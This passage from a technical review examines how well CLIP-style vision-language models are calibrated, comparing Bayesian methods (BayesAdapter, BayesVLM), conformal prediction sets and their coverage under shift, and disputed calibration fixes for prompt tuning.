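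But the comparison doesn't show that BayesAdapter is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The thresholds apply to the reported confidence, so an underconfident method gets low coverage even if it ranks the images perfectly. Dividing CLAP's logits by a temperature below 1 would raise its coverage without retraining. A fairer test of ranking would accept the same share of images from each method and compare the accuracies. BayesAdapter still has a practical advantage because it doesn't need separate labelled images to fit a temperature, and Morales-Álvarez and colleagues assume the user has no such images.

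BayesAdapter's advantage at 99% is less certain with ResNet-50. In the main results, its coverage is 13.4%, compared with 10.1% for CrossModal. In a separate test of BayesAdapter's settings, the same configuration covered only 9.2%, although its accuracy and ECE were almost unchanged.

### A Laplace approximation for the pretrained model

BayesVLM adds uncertainty estimates to CLIP without further training. In *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*, Baumann, Li and colleagues (2024) apply it to the two matrices that project the image and text encoders' outputs into the shared space, and keep the encoders fixed.

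The method uses a Laplace approximation, which treats the trained weights as the peak of the posterior and estimates its width from the curvature of the loss. If a small change in a weight raises the loss sharply, the data leave little doubt about its value. For a single weight, the approximation is

variance = 1 / (τ · curvature + λ)

where λ is the precision of the prior (1 divided by its variance) and τ sets how much weight the data get. For whole matrices, Baumann and colleagues use an approximation that combines two smaller matrices, which they estimate from about 328,000 of CLIP's pretraining pairs.

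Uncertain projection matrices give uncertain embeddings. The variance is larger for images whose features point in directions that were rare in the pretraining sample. The method then computes the mean and variance of each cosine similarity with a formula, so it doesn't need to sample. The last step converts these into class probabilities with the probit approximation, which in its standard form uses

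corrected logit of c = (average logit of c) / √(1 + π · (variance of that logit) / 8)

If the three breeds have logits of 28, 26 and 24, each with a variance of 4, all the logits shrink by a factor of 1.6 and the confidence falls from 0.87 to 0.73.

Baumann and colleagues tested frozen models on seven datasets (flowers, food, scenes, human actions, ImageNet-R and two sets of small photographs). They compared BayesVLM with a temperature fitted on labelled ImageNet images. The ECEs in the table are averages over the seven:

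| Model | No correction (%) | Temperature scaling (%) | BayesVLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| SigLIP | 3.8 | 4.8 | 3.5 |

With ViT-B/32, BayesVLM had the lowest ECE on every dataset. With ViT-L/14, its advantage over temperature scaling was small, and temperature scaling did better on the human action and scene datasets. With SigLIP, BayesVLM worsened calibration on four of the seven datasets. Baumann and colleagues didn't have SigLIP's pretraining data, so they estimated the curvature from other image-text pairs.

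BayesVLM lowered the ECE of ViT-B/32 on shifted images. On sketches, ECE fell from 16% to 8%, compared with 13% for temperature scaling. On the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, it fell from 33% to 23%, but temperature scaling lowered it further, to 18%. Accuracy with BayesVLM on ImageNet-A was 27%, so an ECE of 23% almost certainly means the model was still very overconfident, with an average confidence of about 50%. This suggests that BayesVLM underestimates the model's uncertainty there, although Baumann and colleagues write that it shows no sign of doing so on these shifted sets.

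These tests don't show whether a Laplace approximation would fix a tuned model's calibration. Baumann and colleagues used BayesVLM to choose which images to label for fine-tuning the projection layer, and the resulting models often had higher accuracy or lower log loss than with random selection. They did not report ECE for those models.

### Is the posterior more than a temperature?

A posterior could in principle lower confidence only where the training data leave doubt, which a single temperature can't do. BayesAdapter's posterior is too simple for this because its width σ_c is the same in every direction. Image embeddings have length 1, so the noise in a class's logit has a standard deviation of s · σ_c for every image. The noise can differ between classes, but an unusual photograph gets no more of it than a typical one. With a logit scale s of 100 and a width of 0.01, the standard deviation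 is 1. For two classes, averaging over this noise has nearly the same effect as a temperature of 1.34, which lowers a confidence of 0.88 to about 0.82.

BayesVLM's variance depends on the image and the class name. The variance of the similarity grew when Baumann and colleagues covered more and more of an example picture with grey squares, or replaced letters in its description.

Even so, they chose the data weight τ much as one chooses a temperature, by minimising the log loss on labelled ImageNet images. A larger τ narrows the posterior and raises confidence. On CIFAR-100, raising τ from 1 to 9 increased ECE from 2.58% to 5.29%, most of the way back to the uncorrected model's 6.31%. (At the default of 4, ECE should therefore be about 4.5%, but the main results give 1.92%, so the two tests must differ in some other setting.)

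BayesVLM and temperature scaling had almost the same log loss with ViT-B/32, both averaging 1.02 over the seven datasets. Log loss depends on the probability given to each image's correct class, so it should fall if a method lowers confidence mainly on misclassified images. BayesVLM's lower ECE is an advantage, but the similar log loss suggests that its image-specific corrections added little overall.

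PCME++, a CLIP-style model trained to output a Gaussian distribution for each image and caption, provides a better test of using the variance. Predicting from the means alone gave an average ECE of 12.5% over the same seven datasets. Adding the variances with Baumann and colleagues' formula lowered it to 6.7% at the same accuracy. There was no temperature-scaled version for comparison, so it is still unclear whether lowering confidence overall would have worked as well.

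### Badly estimated posteriors

A posterior of the wrong width can make calibration worse than applying no correction. When Baumann and colleagues heavily blurred the images used to estimate the curvature, BayesVLM's ECE on food photographs rose from 1.69% to 11.52%, compared with 3.91% for the uncorrected model. Accuracy stayed at about 80%. Milder changes, such as removing colour, did much less harm. Replacing CLIP's pretraining pairs with a different public collection hardly changed the results on most datasets, but ECE on scenes rose from 2.06% to 3.89%.

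BayesAdapter seems less sensitive to its prior. Varying the prior's standard deviation from 0.0001 to 1 changed its ECE with ResNet-50 only between 4.17% and 4.79%. However, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 58.7% with the narrowest prior, which leaves the classifier little freedom to learn, and coverage at 99% confidence ranged from 3% to 12%. The choice of prior therefore still matters to a user who needs high coverage.

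### Plausible prompts with the same mistake

Averaging predictions helps only when the plausible models disagree, but prompts trained on the same few images with the same loss may all inflate confidence in the same way.

On new aircraft classes, CoOp's average confidence is roughly 55% and its accuracy 25%. Suppose three prompts each give their own choice a probability of 0.55 and the others' choices 0.10. After averaging, confidence is still 0.40 if two prompts agree, and it falls to 0.25 only if all three choose different classes. Averaging would therefore remove CoOp's overconfidence on these classes only if the prompts disagreed a great deal or if it also raised accuracy considerably. Prompts drawn from a posterior could in principle disagree that much, because the training images don't directly constrain how prompts behave with new class names. Many studies already train CoOp three times,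 so this could be tested without further training by averaging the softmax outputs of those runs and measuring ECE on the new classes.

Baumann and colleagues tested a method that combines predictions over 64 crops of each image instead of over different parameters. With ViT-B/32, it raised accuracy on four of the seven datasets but did not improve calibration. Its average ECE was 6.5%, slightly above the frozen model's 6.2%, and it took about 80 times as much computation per image.

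The Bayesian methods require much less computation than that. BayesVLM added under 5% to the running time of the base-sized CLIP model and under 1% to that of the largest. In Derakhshani and colleagues' test on satellite images, averaging over 20 prompts took 0.04 seconds instead of 0.02, and 80 prompts took 0.13 seconds. BayesAdapter took 27 seconds to train on Caltech101 with 16 images per class, compared with 21 for CLAP.

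## Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

A Bayesian method can still be overconfident if its posterior is too narrow. Conformal prediction leaves the model's confidences unchanged but outputs a set of labels, such as {boxer, bulldog}, instead of a single label. The set contains the correct label at a chosen rate, for example for 90% of images. This works for any classifier, however badly calibrated, because the size of the sets depends on how the model scored the correct labels of other images.

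In this section, coverage means the share of sets that contain the correct class. (In the tests of BayesAdapter, it meant the share of images that passed a confidence threshold.)

### From labelled images to a set

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs n labelled images that played no part in training. If α is the error rate the user accepts, the steps are:

1. Compute a score for the correct label of each of the n images. A high score means that the label fits the model's output badly.
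2. Sort the n scores and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
3. For a new image, compute the score of every label on the list, and keep all labels whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 images and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 · 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the correct label with 90% probability.

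The coverage guarantee requires only that the images be exchangeable, meaning that swapping the new image with any of the labelled ones would not change the probability of the data. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this assumption. The guarantee holds for any model, but a poor model needs larger sets than a good one to reach the same coverage. A set that lists every class always contains the right one, so coverage figures mean little without set sizes.

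Three scores are common in work on CLIP:

LAC score of y = 1 − p(y | x)

APS score of y = sum of p(j | x) over all labels j that are at least as probable as y

RAPS score of y = APS score of y + λ · max(0, rank of y − k)

LAC (least ambiguous classifier) keeps every label above a fixed probability. APS (adaptive prediction sets) adds up the probabilities from the top of the list, so it tends to include more labels when the model is unsure. RAPS adds a penalty for labels far down the list. In the example with three breeds, the probabilities were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The LAC scores are 0.33, 0.76 and 0.91, so a threshold of 0.80 keeps the first two breeds. The APS scores are 0.67, 0.91 and 1.00, and with λ = 0.01 and k = 1 the RAPS scores are 0.67, 0.92 and 1.02. (Many implementations multiply the last probability in the APS sum by a random number between 0 and 1, which makes the coverage exact.)

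### What a 90% guarantee leaves open

The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all images and classes. If ten classes are equally common, a method that always includes the correct label for nine of them and never for the tenth has 90% coverage. The guarantee also does not apply to a subset of images selected by their prediction sets, such as those whose set contains only one label.

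The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 labelled images, the long-run coverage of a single threshold varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With fewer than 9 images at 90% coverage, or fewer than 19 at 95%, the required rank is higher than the number of images, and the only valid prediction set is the full list of classes.

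### Smaller sets for the frozen model

Frozen CLIP suits split conformal prediction well because it hasn't trained on the user's labels, which leaves all of them available for setting the threshold. But its prediction sets can be large where its accuracy is poor. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025) proposes Conf-OT, which adjusts the model's outputs on calibration and test images together to try to shrink the sets.

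Conf-OT puts the exponentials of the logits into a table with a row for each class and a column for each image. It then alternately rescales the rows, so that each class's total matches its share of the calibration labels, and the columns, so that every image has the same total. This is the Sinkhorn algorithm from optimal transport, and three rounds are enough. If CLIP's probabilities for "boxer" average 20% across all images but only 10% of the calibration images show boxers, the method lowers the "boxer" score for every image.

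The table gives averages over 15 datasets with CLIP ViT-B/16. The class gap is the average absolute difference, in percentage points, between each class's coverage and the target.

| Score | Set size at 90% | Class gap at 90% | Set size at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 5.52 → 4.40 | 10.37 → 9.48 | 10.24 → 7.99 |
| APS | 9.87 → 7.64 | 8.39 → 7.44 | 16.92 → 12.58 |
| RAPS | 8.12 → 6.68 | 8.50 → 7.48 | 12.66 → 10.11 |

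Coverage stayed within 0.1 points of the target in every case, and accuracy rose from 63.8% to 66.7%. The adjustment added about 0.2 seconds per dataset on an ordinary processor. Two other methods that also use the test images took 11 to 12 seconds and more than 8 GB of graphics memory. One of them, TransCLIP, slightly missed the 90% target with LAC and APS.

Much of the improvement comes from knowing how common each class is. When Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues assumed equally common classes instead, LAC sets shrank only to 5.32 labels and APS sets to 8.72. The class frequencies come from the calibration labels alone, so calibration and test images are treated differently, which slightly violates the exchangeability that the coverage guarantee requires. The measured coverage suggests this hardly matters in practice.

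These experiments used half of each test set for calibration, or 25,000 labelled images for ImageNet. When only a tenth was used for calibration, the frozen model's LAC sets grew to 7.71 labels, while those from Conf-OT stayed at 4.53.

### Adapting and calibrating on the same few images

A user with 16 labelled images per class usually wants to adapt the model with them. Reusing the same images to set the threshold breaks exchangeability. Training has raised the probabilities of their correct labels, so their scores are lower than those of new images. The threshold is then too strict, and the sets miss the correct label too often. Splitting the images, say 8 per class for training and 8 for the threshold, keeps the guarantee but makes the model less accurate and the threshold noisier.

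Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025), in *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, avoid the split by including the test image in the training. For each test image and each class c, their method does the following:

1. Pretend that the test image belongs to class c, and add it to the labelled images.
2. Fit a classifier to the enlarged set.
3. Use this classifier to score the labelled images and the test image.
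4. Include c in the prediction set if the test image's score is no higher than the threshold from the labelled images.

When c is the correct class, the test image has had the same influence on the classifier as every other image, so the scores are exchangeable again, provided the fit does not depend on the order of the images.

The price is one fit per class for every test image. To make this affordable, they replace gradient training with a formula:

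weights of class c = text embedding of c + sum of the image embeddings labelled c

A class's name has less influence when the class has more images. In a task with 16 tissue classes, fitting the classifier with the formula took about 30 milliseconds per test image, while gradient descent took at least 2.8 seconds. At 2.8 seconds each, the 30,000 test images would take about 23 hours. With 1,000 classes, even the formula would require 1,000 fits per image.

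The experiments covered three medical CLIP-style models, for tissue, retina and chest X-ray images, on nine tasks with 4 to 19 classes. With 16 images per class, adaptation raised accuracy by an average of 16.9 points. Adapting and then calibrating on the same images missed the coverage target. Full conformal adaptation stayed close to the target, with sets nearly 27% smaller than those of the frozen model. Its coverage was also more even across classes. At a 95% target with APS, its class coverage gap was 4.24 points, compared with 5.54 for the frozen model and 6.08 when the same labeled images were used for both adaptation and calibration.

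Even ordinary split conformal prediction on the frozen model missed its coverage target on some tasks, including prostate cancer grading and the staging of a retinal disease. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues point out that the test images came from different patients than the calibration images, and that a calibration set with the same number of images per class doesn't reflect how common the diseases are. In medicine, exchangeability can therefore fail without any obvious change in the kind of image.

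The sets can still give a doctor useful information. For grading prostate disease and diabetic eye disease, they were small for the extreme grades and larger for the middle ones, which human graders also confuse.

### Prompt learning with separate calibration images

Adaptation makes prediction sets much smaller when there are enough labels both to adapt the model and to calibrate the sets. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez et al., 2024) compares adapted versions of CLIP with the frozen model. The table gives average set sizes at 90% target coverage on ordinary images from 11 datasets and on the shifted versions of ImageNet.

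| Model | LAC, ordinary | APS, ordinary | LAC, shifted | APS, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 5.29 | 6.98 | 7.68 | 19.22 |
| CoOp | 2.07 | 2.87 | 7.86 | 16.35 |
| KgCoOp | 2.10 | 3.11 | 7.54 | 16.68 |
| CLAP | 2.13 | 3.52 | 7.55 | 17.41 |

On ordinary images, the LAC sets of all three adapted models contained less than half as many labels as before adaptation. On shifted images, where adaptation adds little accuracy, the sets hardly changed in size.

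Fillioux and colleagues link the smaller prediction sets to earlier evidence that adapted models are overconfident. Higher accuracy is a simpler explanation. In the standard tests, CoOp's ECE on trained classes was about 3%, no worse than the frozen model's. LAC sets also shrank as much as APS sets, even though overconfidence mainly affects APS.

### Better calibration can mean larger sets

Surprisingly, overconfidence can shrink prediction sets. Many users of conformal prediction apply temperature scaling first because they assume it helps. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on ordinary classifiers in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 8.79% to 3.62% but enlarged the average APS set from 4.91 to 6.69 labels, with 90% coverage in both cases. Five other calibration methods also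 made the sets larger. For LAC, they found no clear relation between calibration and set size.

A temperature above 1 moves probability from the top label to the rest, so APS can include more labels before the running total passes the threshold. The threshold also falls, but in these experiments it did not fall enough to compensate. Lowering the temperature from 1.3 to 0.5 cut the sets of one ImageNet classifier from about 20 labels to 5. Below about 0.2 the sets grew again, because the computer rounded the smallest probabilities to zero and could no longer rank the labels.

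Xi and colleagues also prove that every label's APS score rises as the temperature falls, and they derive an upper bound on the expected set size that falls with the temperature. A falling bound doesn't prove that the sets themselves shrink, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

The effect on CLIP is similar but smaller. Fillioux and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image features for ImageNet and applied a temperature of 1.1. ECE fell from 2.70% to 1.63%, and the average APS set grew from 9.50 to 11.11 labels. LAC and RAPS sets became slightly smaller.

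These results don't justify leaving a model miscalibrated if someone will read its probabilities. A user who needs only the prediction sets can choose the temperature for that purpose, as Xi and colleagues' method ConfTS does. However, Sharma and Dutta (2026) found in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* that, for CLIP-style models on sketches, sharper probabilities shrank the sets only by lowering coverage of the hardest classes.

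Researchers are still working on the scores. For example, *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) reports sets 7% to 16% smaller than those of standard conformal prediction on five datasets with CLIP ViT-B/16, at about the same 95% coverage.

### Coverage on shifted images

If the threshold comes from photographs and the new images are sketches, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer applies. Fillioux and colleagues found in 2024 that APS nevertheless kept close to 90% coverage on the shifted versions of ImageNet, at the cost of much larger sets, while LAC and RAPS fell further short. Sharma and Dutta's later audit gives a less favourable picture. They set the threshold on 25,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested three frozen models of the same size, with these APS coverages:

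| Test set | CLIP (%) | OpenCLIP (%) | SigLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 88.8 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 86.1 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 90.1 | 87.5 | 90.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 81.7 | 64.9 | 73.9 |

The shortfall is small except on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A. LAC's coverage was far lower, at 77% to 84% on sketches and 29% to 45% on ImageNet-A. APS holds up better because its sets grow. CLIP's sets averaged 11.5 labels for ordinary photographs and 26.7 for sketches. But under the heaviest random noise, SigLIP's coverage was only 53%, even though the models' sets averaged between 146 and 271 labels.

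(SigLIP's own scores are separate yes-or-no probabilities that don't add up to 1, so the APS sum loses its meaning. Applied to them directly, APS gave sets of 568 labels on ordinary photographs. After a softmax, the average was 5.)

A partial remedy is to calibrate on images harder than those the model will classify. Thresholds set on labelled sketches gave 91% to 92% coverage on ImageNet-V2. But the user has to know in advance which kind of image is harder and have labelled examples of it.

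### Classes whose sets miss the truth

Coverage on sketches averages 86% but varies widely between classes. For all three models, Sharma and Dutta found that 10% to 12% of the 1,000 classes had less than 70% coverage, and for the worst class the set never contained the correct label. Chance can't explain this variation, because with 50 sketches per class, a method with true coverage of 90% in every class would leave almost none below 70%.

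Coverage was lowest for the classes that the model recognised worst in sketches (correlation about 0.7). The prediction set nearly always contained the correct class when the model's first choice was right, but only 65% to 75% of the time when it was wrong. A class's accuracy, coverage and confidence on ordinary photographs were poor predictors of its coverage on sketches, with correlations no higher than 0.19. Some classes can have low coverage even without a distribution shift. On ordinary photographs from StanfordCars, CLIP reached its 90% target overall, but coverage for the worst class was 18%.

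The standard correction, Mondrian conformal prediction, computes a separate threshold for each class. A clustered version groups similar classes and computes one threshold per group. The table compares the two methods on sketches, using CLIP with APS scores.

| Correction | Data from sketches | Coverage (%) | Worst class (%) | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 86.2 | 0 | 26.7 |
| Class thresholds from photographs | None | 87.3 | 0 | 45.3 |
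| Clustered thresholds from photographs | None | 83.0 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT | Unlabelled images | 89.8 | 0 | 27.9 |
| Class thresholds from sketches | Labelled images | 91.1 | 75 | 39.2 |

Conf-OT restored average coverage but not coverage of the worst class. Per-class thresholds set on photographs failed because they were nearly unrelated to the thresholds that sketches required. Using the model's own predictions in place of sketch labels did worse, with overall coverage of 61% to 71%, because those predictions are wrong for the same classes that have low coverage. Raising the coverage target to 99.9% increased the worst class's coverage to only 31%, with an average of 453 labels per set.

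Only labelled sketches helped substantially, bringing coverage for the worst class to 75%. By a binomial calculation, even if every class truly had 90% coverage and 50 test images, the lowest of 1,000 classes would typically come out near 74% by chance. Sharma and Dutta are therefore too harsh in describing the 75% as still below target.

The number of labelled images is a more serious obstacle. With 5 sketches per class, every prediction set contained all 1,000 classes, and with 15 per class, coverage for the worst class was only about 53%. The usual 16 images per class are therefore barely enough to set a separate threshold for each class at 90% coverage, and too few at 95%.

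Mondrian thresholds are more practical when there are few classes. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) tested them with BiomedCLIP, a medical CLIP-style model, on seven kinds of skin lesion. A single threshold gave 96.0% coverage overall but 60.0% for the worst class. Class thresholds raised the worst class to 93.0%, but the average set grew from 5.05 to 6.16 of the seven diagnoses, so it excluded less than one diagnosis on average. On images from an outside collection, the worst class had 21.1% coverage with a single threshold and 92.8% with class thresholds, a much better result than on ImageNet's sketches. That high coverage was easy to achieve if those sets also included nearly all seven diagnoses.

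A system can also decline to answer when the set is too large. When Sharma and Dutta kept only sketches with at most 5 labels in the set, CLIP answered for 47% of all sketches with 88% coverage, and SigLIP answered for 74% with 90% coverage. These are observed rates without a guarantee, and someone else must label the hard images that the system declines.

### New classes without labelled images

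New classes break exchangeability, even if the photographs are otherwise similar, because the calibration set contains no examples of them. The closest test of this in Sharma and Dutta's audit adds class names to the list after calibration. Adding 750 names reduced LAC coverage from 90% to between 78% and 80%, because each extra name takes some probability away from the correct one while LAC's threshold stays fixed. APS coverage fell by at most 3.7 points, since most of the added names ranked below the correct one. But every test image still belonged to one of the original classes, so the experiment does not measure coverage on new classes.

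Coverage on new classes could be far worse for a model tuned with CoOp. On the pathology images, its accuracy was 92.5% on trained tissue types but only 31.6% on new ones. A LAC threshold that gives 90% coverage on the trained types can exclude nearly all the wrong predictions on those types, so it would probably admit only labels with high probabilities. If it admits only labels with probabilities above 0.5, each set contains at most one label, and coverage on the new types can't exceed the model's 31.6% accuracy on them.

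The usual form of Conf-OT can't fix this because it takes the class frequencies from the calibration labels. A new class has a frequency of zero in those labels, so its adjusted score would be zero for every image.

Some labelled images of the new classes are therefore necessary. For average coverage, about 100 images drawn at random from these classes are enough to set a threshold, even if some classes don't appear among them. The coverage of any single class would remain unknown, but setting a separate threshold for each class or retraining would need far more images.

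## Where the explanations disagree and what direct comparisons show

Most people who adapt CLIP have no labelled images of the new classes, so they have to choose a calibration fix based on published comparisons. The explanations behind the fixes contradict each other on some points, and several of the comparisons are less direct than they appear.

### Are tuned models underconfident on trained classes?

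Wang et al. (2024) wrote that tuned models tend to be underconfident on the classes they were tuned on and overconfident on new ones. Sharifdeen et al. and Ahamed et al. both start from this claim. Wang, Li and Wei disagree about CoOp, which they found well calibrated on the classes it was tuned on. They attribute underconfidence to penalties such as the one in KgCoOp.

The averages support Wang, Li and Wei. Even in the 2024 results, CoOp (2.95%) and MaPLe (2.76%) have a lower ECE on trained classes than the frozen model (3.58%). With SigLIP, Ahamed and colleagues found that all nine tuning methods had a lower ECE on trained classes (1.60% to 4.20%) than the frozen model (4.64%).

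The choice of examples explains part of the disagreement. The 2024 paper illustrates its claim with the flowers dataset, while Wang, Li and Wei used cars. A diagram in Sharifdeen and colleagues' supplement also shows the same ECEs as MaPLe gets on flowers. Tuning raises accuracy on the flower classes used for training by more than 20 points, so underconfidence is likely there.

ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the 2024 temperature-scaling results give some evidence of which one CoOp shows on the trained classes. CoOp is overconfident on most new classes. If a temperature fitted on the trained classes makes the new-class ECE worse, it probably raised confidence, which means CoOp was underconfident on the trained classes. An improvement in new-class ECE suggests that CoOp was overconfident on both sets of classes.

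| Dataset | CoOp new-class ECE (%), before → after temperature scaling | Likely error on trained classes | Trained-class ECE (%), Wang and colleagues | Trained-class ECE (%), Sharifdeen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 18.34 → 25.16 | Underconfident | 2.26 | 4.93 |
| StanfordCars | 12.50 → 15.78 | Underconfident | 2.76 | 3.73 |
| EuroSAT | 12.71 → 15.71 | Underconfident | 1.33 | 1.75 |
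| ImageNet | 10.69 → 7.33 | Overconfident | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| SUN397 | 13.70 → 7.44 | Overconfident | 4.42 | 8.11 |
| DTD | 26.86 → 10.67 | Overconfident | 6.47 | 12.17 |
| FGVCAircraft | 28.44 → 24.21 | Overconfident | 5.56 | 25.70 |

(The table leaves out pets and Caltech101, where the change was under half a point, and food and human actions, where the fitted temperature also worsened calibration on the trained classes. The EuroSAT result is weak, because its temperature came from 20 images.)

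So CoOp is probably overconfident on some datasets and underconfident on others. Its largest errors on trained classes are overconfident ones, and these also grew most in the 2026 study. Aircraft alone accounts for more than half of the difference between the two average ECEs, 2.95% and 6.35%. Sharifdeen and colleagues trained with a learning rate of 0.005 and batches of 8, compared with 0.002 and 32 in 2024, which means four times as many steps per epoch, each with a higher learning rate. More training steps or a higher learning rate may therefore make CoOp overconfident even on the classes it trains on.

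Calibration also depends on the number of training images, which Ahamed and colleagues varied from 4 to 32 per class. Without a calibration fix, ECE on the trained classes was higher with few images, while ECE on new classes rose as images were added. Results from only the usual 16 images per class don't show these trends.

Existing methods would be enough to settle the dispute. For each dataset, a study could report average confidence minus accuracy for the frozen model and for the tuned model at several points in training, under both sets of training settings.

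### Spread, range and margin in one set of logits

The second dispute is over whether the spread of the text embeddings, the logit range or the margin predicts miscalibration. Suppose a photograph of a boxer gets logits of 28 for "boxer", 26 for "bulldog" and 18 for "airliner".

| Change | Logits | Range | Margin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28, 26, 18 | 10 | 2 | 0.88 |
| All gaps grow by half | 28, 25, 13 | 15 | 3 | 0.95 |
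| Only "airliner" falls | 28, 26, 13 | 15 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Only "bulldog" falls | 28, 24, 18 | 10 | 4 | 0.98 |
| The names move apart at right angles to the image | 28, 26, 18 | 10 | 2 | 0.88 |
| The photograph really shows a bulldog | 28, 26, 18 | 10 | −2 | 0.88 |

If tuning mostly widens all the gaps together, as in the second row, then range, margin and confidence all rise, and each will correlate with overconfidence. The other rows show how these three quantities can change separately. In the last row, the model is unchanged, but the margin is negative because it is defined using the correct label.

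Text spread affects the gap between two logits through the distance between the names:

logit of j − logit of k = s · d · a

The logit gap between two classes is s × d × a, where s is the logit scale, d is the distance between the two text embeddings, and a is the cosine of the angle between the image embedding and the line joining them. Text embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are 0.63 apart, so at a logit scale of 100, a gap of 2 requires an alignment a of only about 0.03. Increasing the distance by 10% at the same alignment raises the gap to 2.2 and the confidence from 0.88 to 0.90. Doubling the alignment to 0.06 at the original distance raises the confidence to 0.98. A small change in alignment can therefore affect confidence more than a noticeable increase in distance.

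When the image embeddings are fixed, the text embeddings can change confidence only by changing the logits. A wider spread of text embeddings could therefore widen the range of the logits, so the two are not really rival causes. Miscalibration also depends on accuracy, which neither spread nor range measures.

None of these studies changes one of the three quantities while holding the others fixed. When Wang, Li and Wei varied the weight of KgCoOp's penalty, spread, confidence and accuracy could all change at once. Sharifdeen and colleagues compared MaPLe's margins under three losses. Their margin loss gave the highest median margin, about 5, and left fewer small margins, while margin-based label smoothing mainly reduced the large ones. They don't report the range or the text spread for these models.

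The closest to a controlled comparison is the test of M-PFT with and without gradient blocking. Blocking the gradient left the class names further apart on average and changed accuracy by no more than 0.3 points on both trained and new classes. It improved calibration on the trained classes but barely changed ECE on new classes (4.08% with blocking, 4.11% without). The extra spread did not harm new classes here, but this is weak evidence because the version without blocking was better calibrated on some datasets, including scenes, aircraft and Caltech101.

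A better test would measure how tuning changes the text spread, the logit range, the gap between the two highest logits and the accuracy across many tuned prompts and datasets. The change that best predicted overconfidence on datasets left out of the analysis would be the best-supported explanation.

### Fixes compared on the same datasets

The third dispute is about which fix works best. The table gives average new-class ECE on the ten standard datasets other than ImageNet. Sharifdeen and colleagues ran temperature scaling, the two range-based methods and their own losses, and Ahamed and colleagues ran M-PFT. Wang and colleagues applied distance-aware calibration (DAC) to different prompts, so the last column shows their own ECE before and after DAC.

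| Method | No fix (%) | Temperature scaling | Training-time normalization | Range penalty | Margin and matching losses | M-PFT | DAC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 12.63 | 9.66 | 7.61 | 5.49 | 5.06 | 4.75 | 14.15 → 7.13 |
| ProDA | 9.03 | – | 5.98 | 5.29 | 3.42 | 3.99 | 4.54 → 4.15 |
| MaPLe | 6.15 | 7.81 | 7.25 | 6.40 | 4.48 | 4.08 | 6.11 → 4.86 |
| CoCoOp | 5.55 | – | 4.79 | 5.85 | 3.86 | 3.79 | 6.76 → 5.15 |
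| PromptSRC | 4.57 | – | 5.65 | 5.90 | 3.80 | 3.74 | 4.06 → 3.81 |
| ProGrad | 4.52 | – | 6.00 | 5.37 | 3.70 | 3.51 | 4.47 → 3.91 |
| KgCoOp | 3.90 | 5.12 | 4.39 | 4.57 | 3.48 | 3.72 | 4.62 → 4.57 |

DAC needs separate treatment because both 2026 papers evidently reused the 2024 figures for these seven methods. In Sharifdeen and colleagues' row for KgCoOp, even the ImageNet entry is the 2024 average over all 11 datasets. Comparing the old DAC results with new baselines is misleading. DAC appears to raise KgCoOp's ECE from 3.90% to 4.57%, although it lowered it slightly in the original runs. It also appears to cut ProDA's ECE by almost 5 points, when the original drop was 0.4 points.

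This corrects the earlier comparison of DAC across studies. Ahamed and colleagues' figures don't confirm DAC's large gain for CoOp or show that DAC harms KgCoOp. Their only new evidence about DAC is that it raised ECE for HiCroPL and MMRL.

The temperature-scaling column has a similar problem. A temperature can't change accuracy, yet CoOp's trained-class accuracy is 83.1% with temperature scaling and 81.0% without it. The two results must come from different training runs, so the difference in their ECEs reflects both the temperature and the retraining.

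On new classes, the range penalty improved calibration for the two most overconfident methods, CoOp and ProDA, and worsened it for the other five. On trained classes it worsened calibration for every method, with ECEs of 8.0% to 10.1%, compared with 3.2% to 6.8% without a fix. The penalty's weight may be unsuitable, since adding the penalty cut trained-class accuracy on satellite images from 90% to 47% for CoOp and from 91% to 37% for MaPLe. Sharifdeen and colleagues say they used the baselines' recommended settings, but they chose the weights of their own losses using three of the test datasets.

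For CoOp on new classes, the range penalty calibrates almost as well as the margin and matching losses. Its average ECE over all 11 datasets is 5.20%, compared with 4.79% for those losses, and the difference comes entirely from the pets dataset. CoOp with the penalty classifies 96.1% of the new pets correctly but has an ECE of 7.42% there, so most of the calibration error must be underconfidence. The margin and matching losses have a larger advantage in accuracy, which is almost 4 points higher.

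M-PFT's results are closer to those of the older margin and matching losses. Over nine tuning methods, the average ECE on new classes is 3.86% for M-PFT and 4.21% for the older losses. Nearly all of this difference comes from MMRL, where M-PFT has an ECE of 3.47% and the older losses have 6.10%. Without MMRL, the averages are 3.91% and 3.98%. On trained classes, the older losses have a slightly lower ECE, at 3.73% compared with 3.85%.

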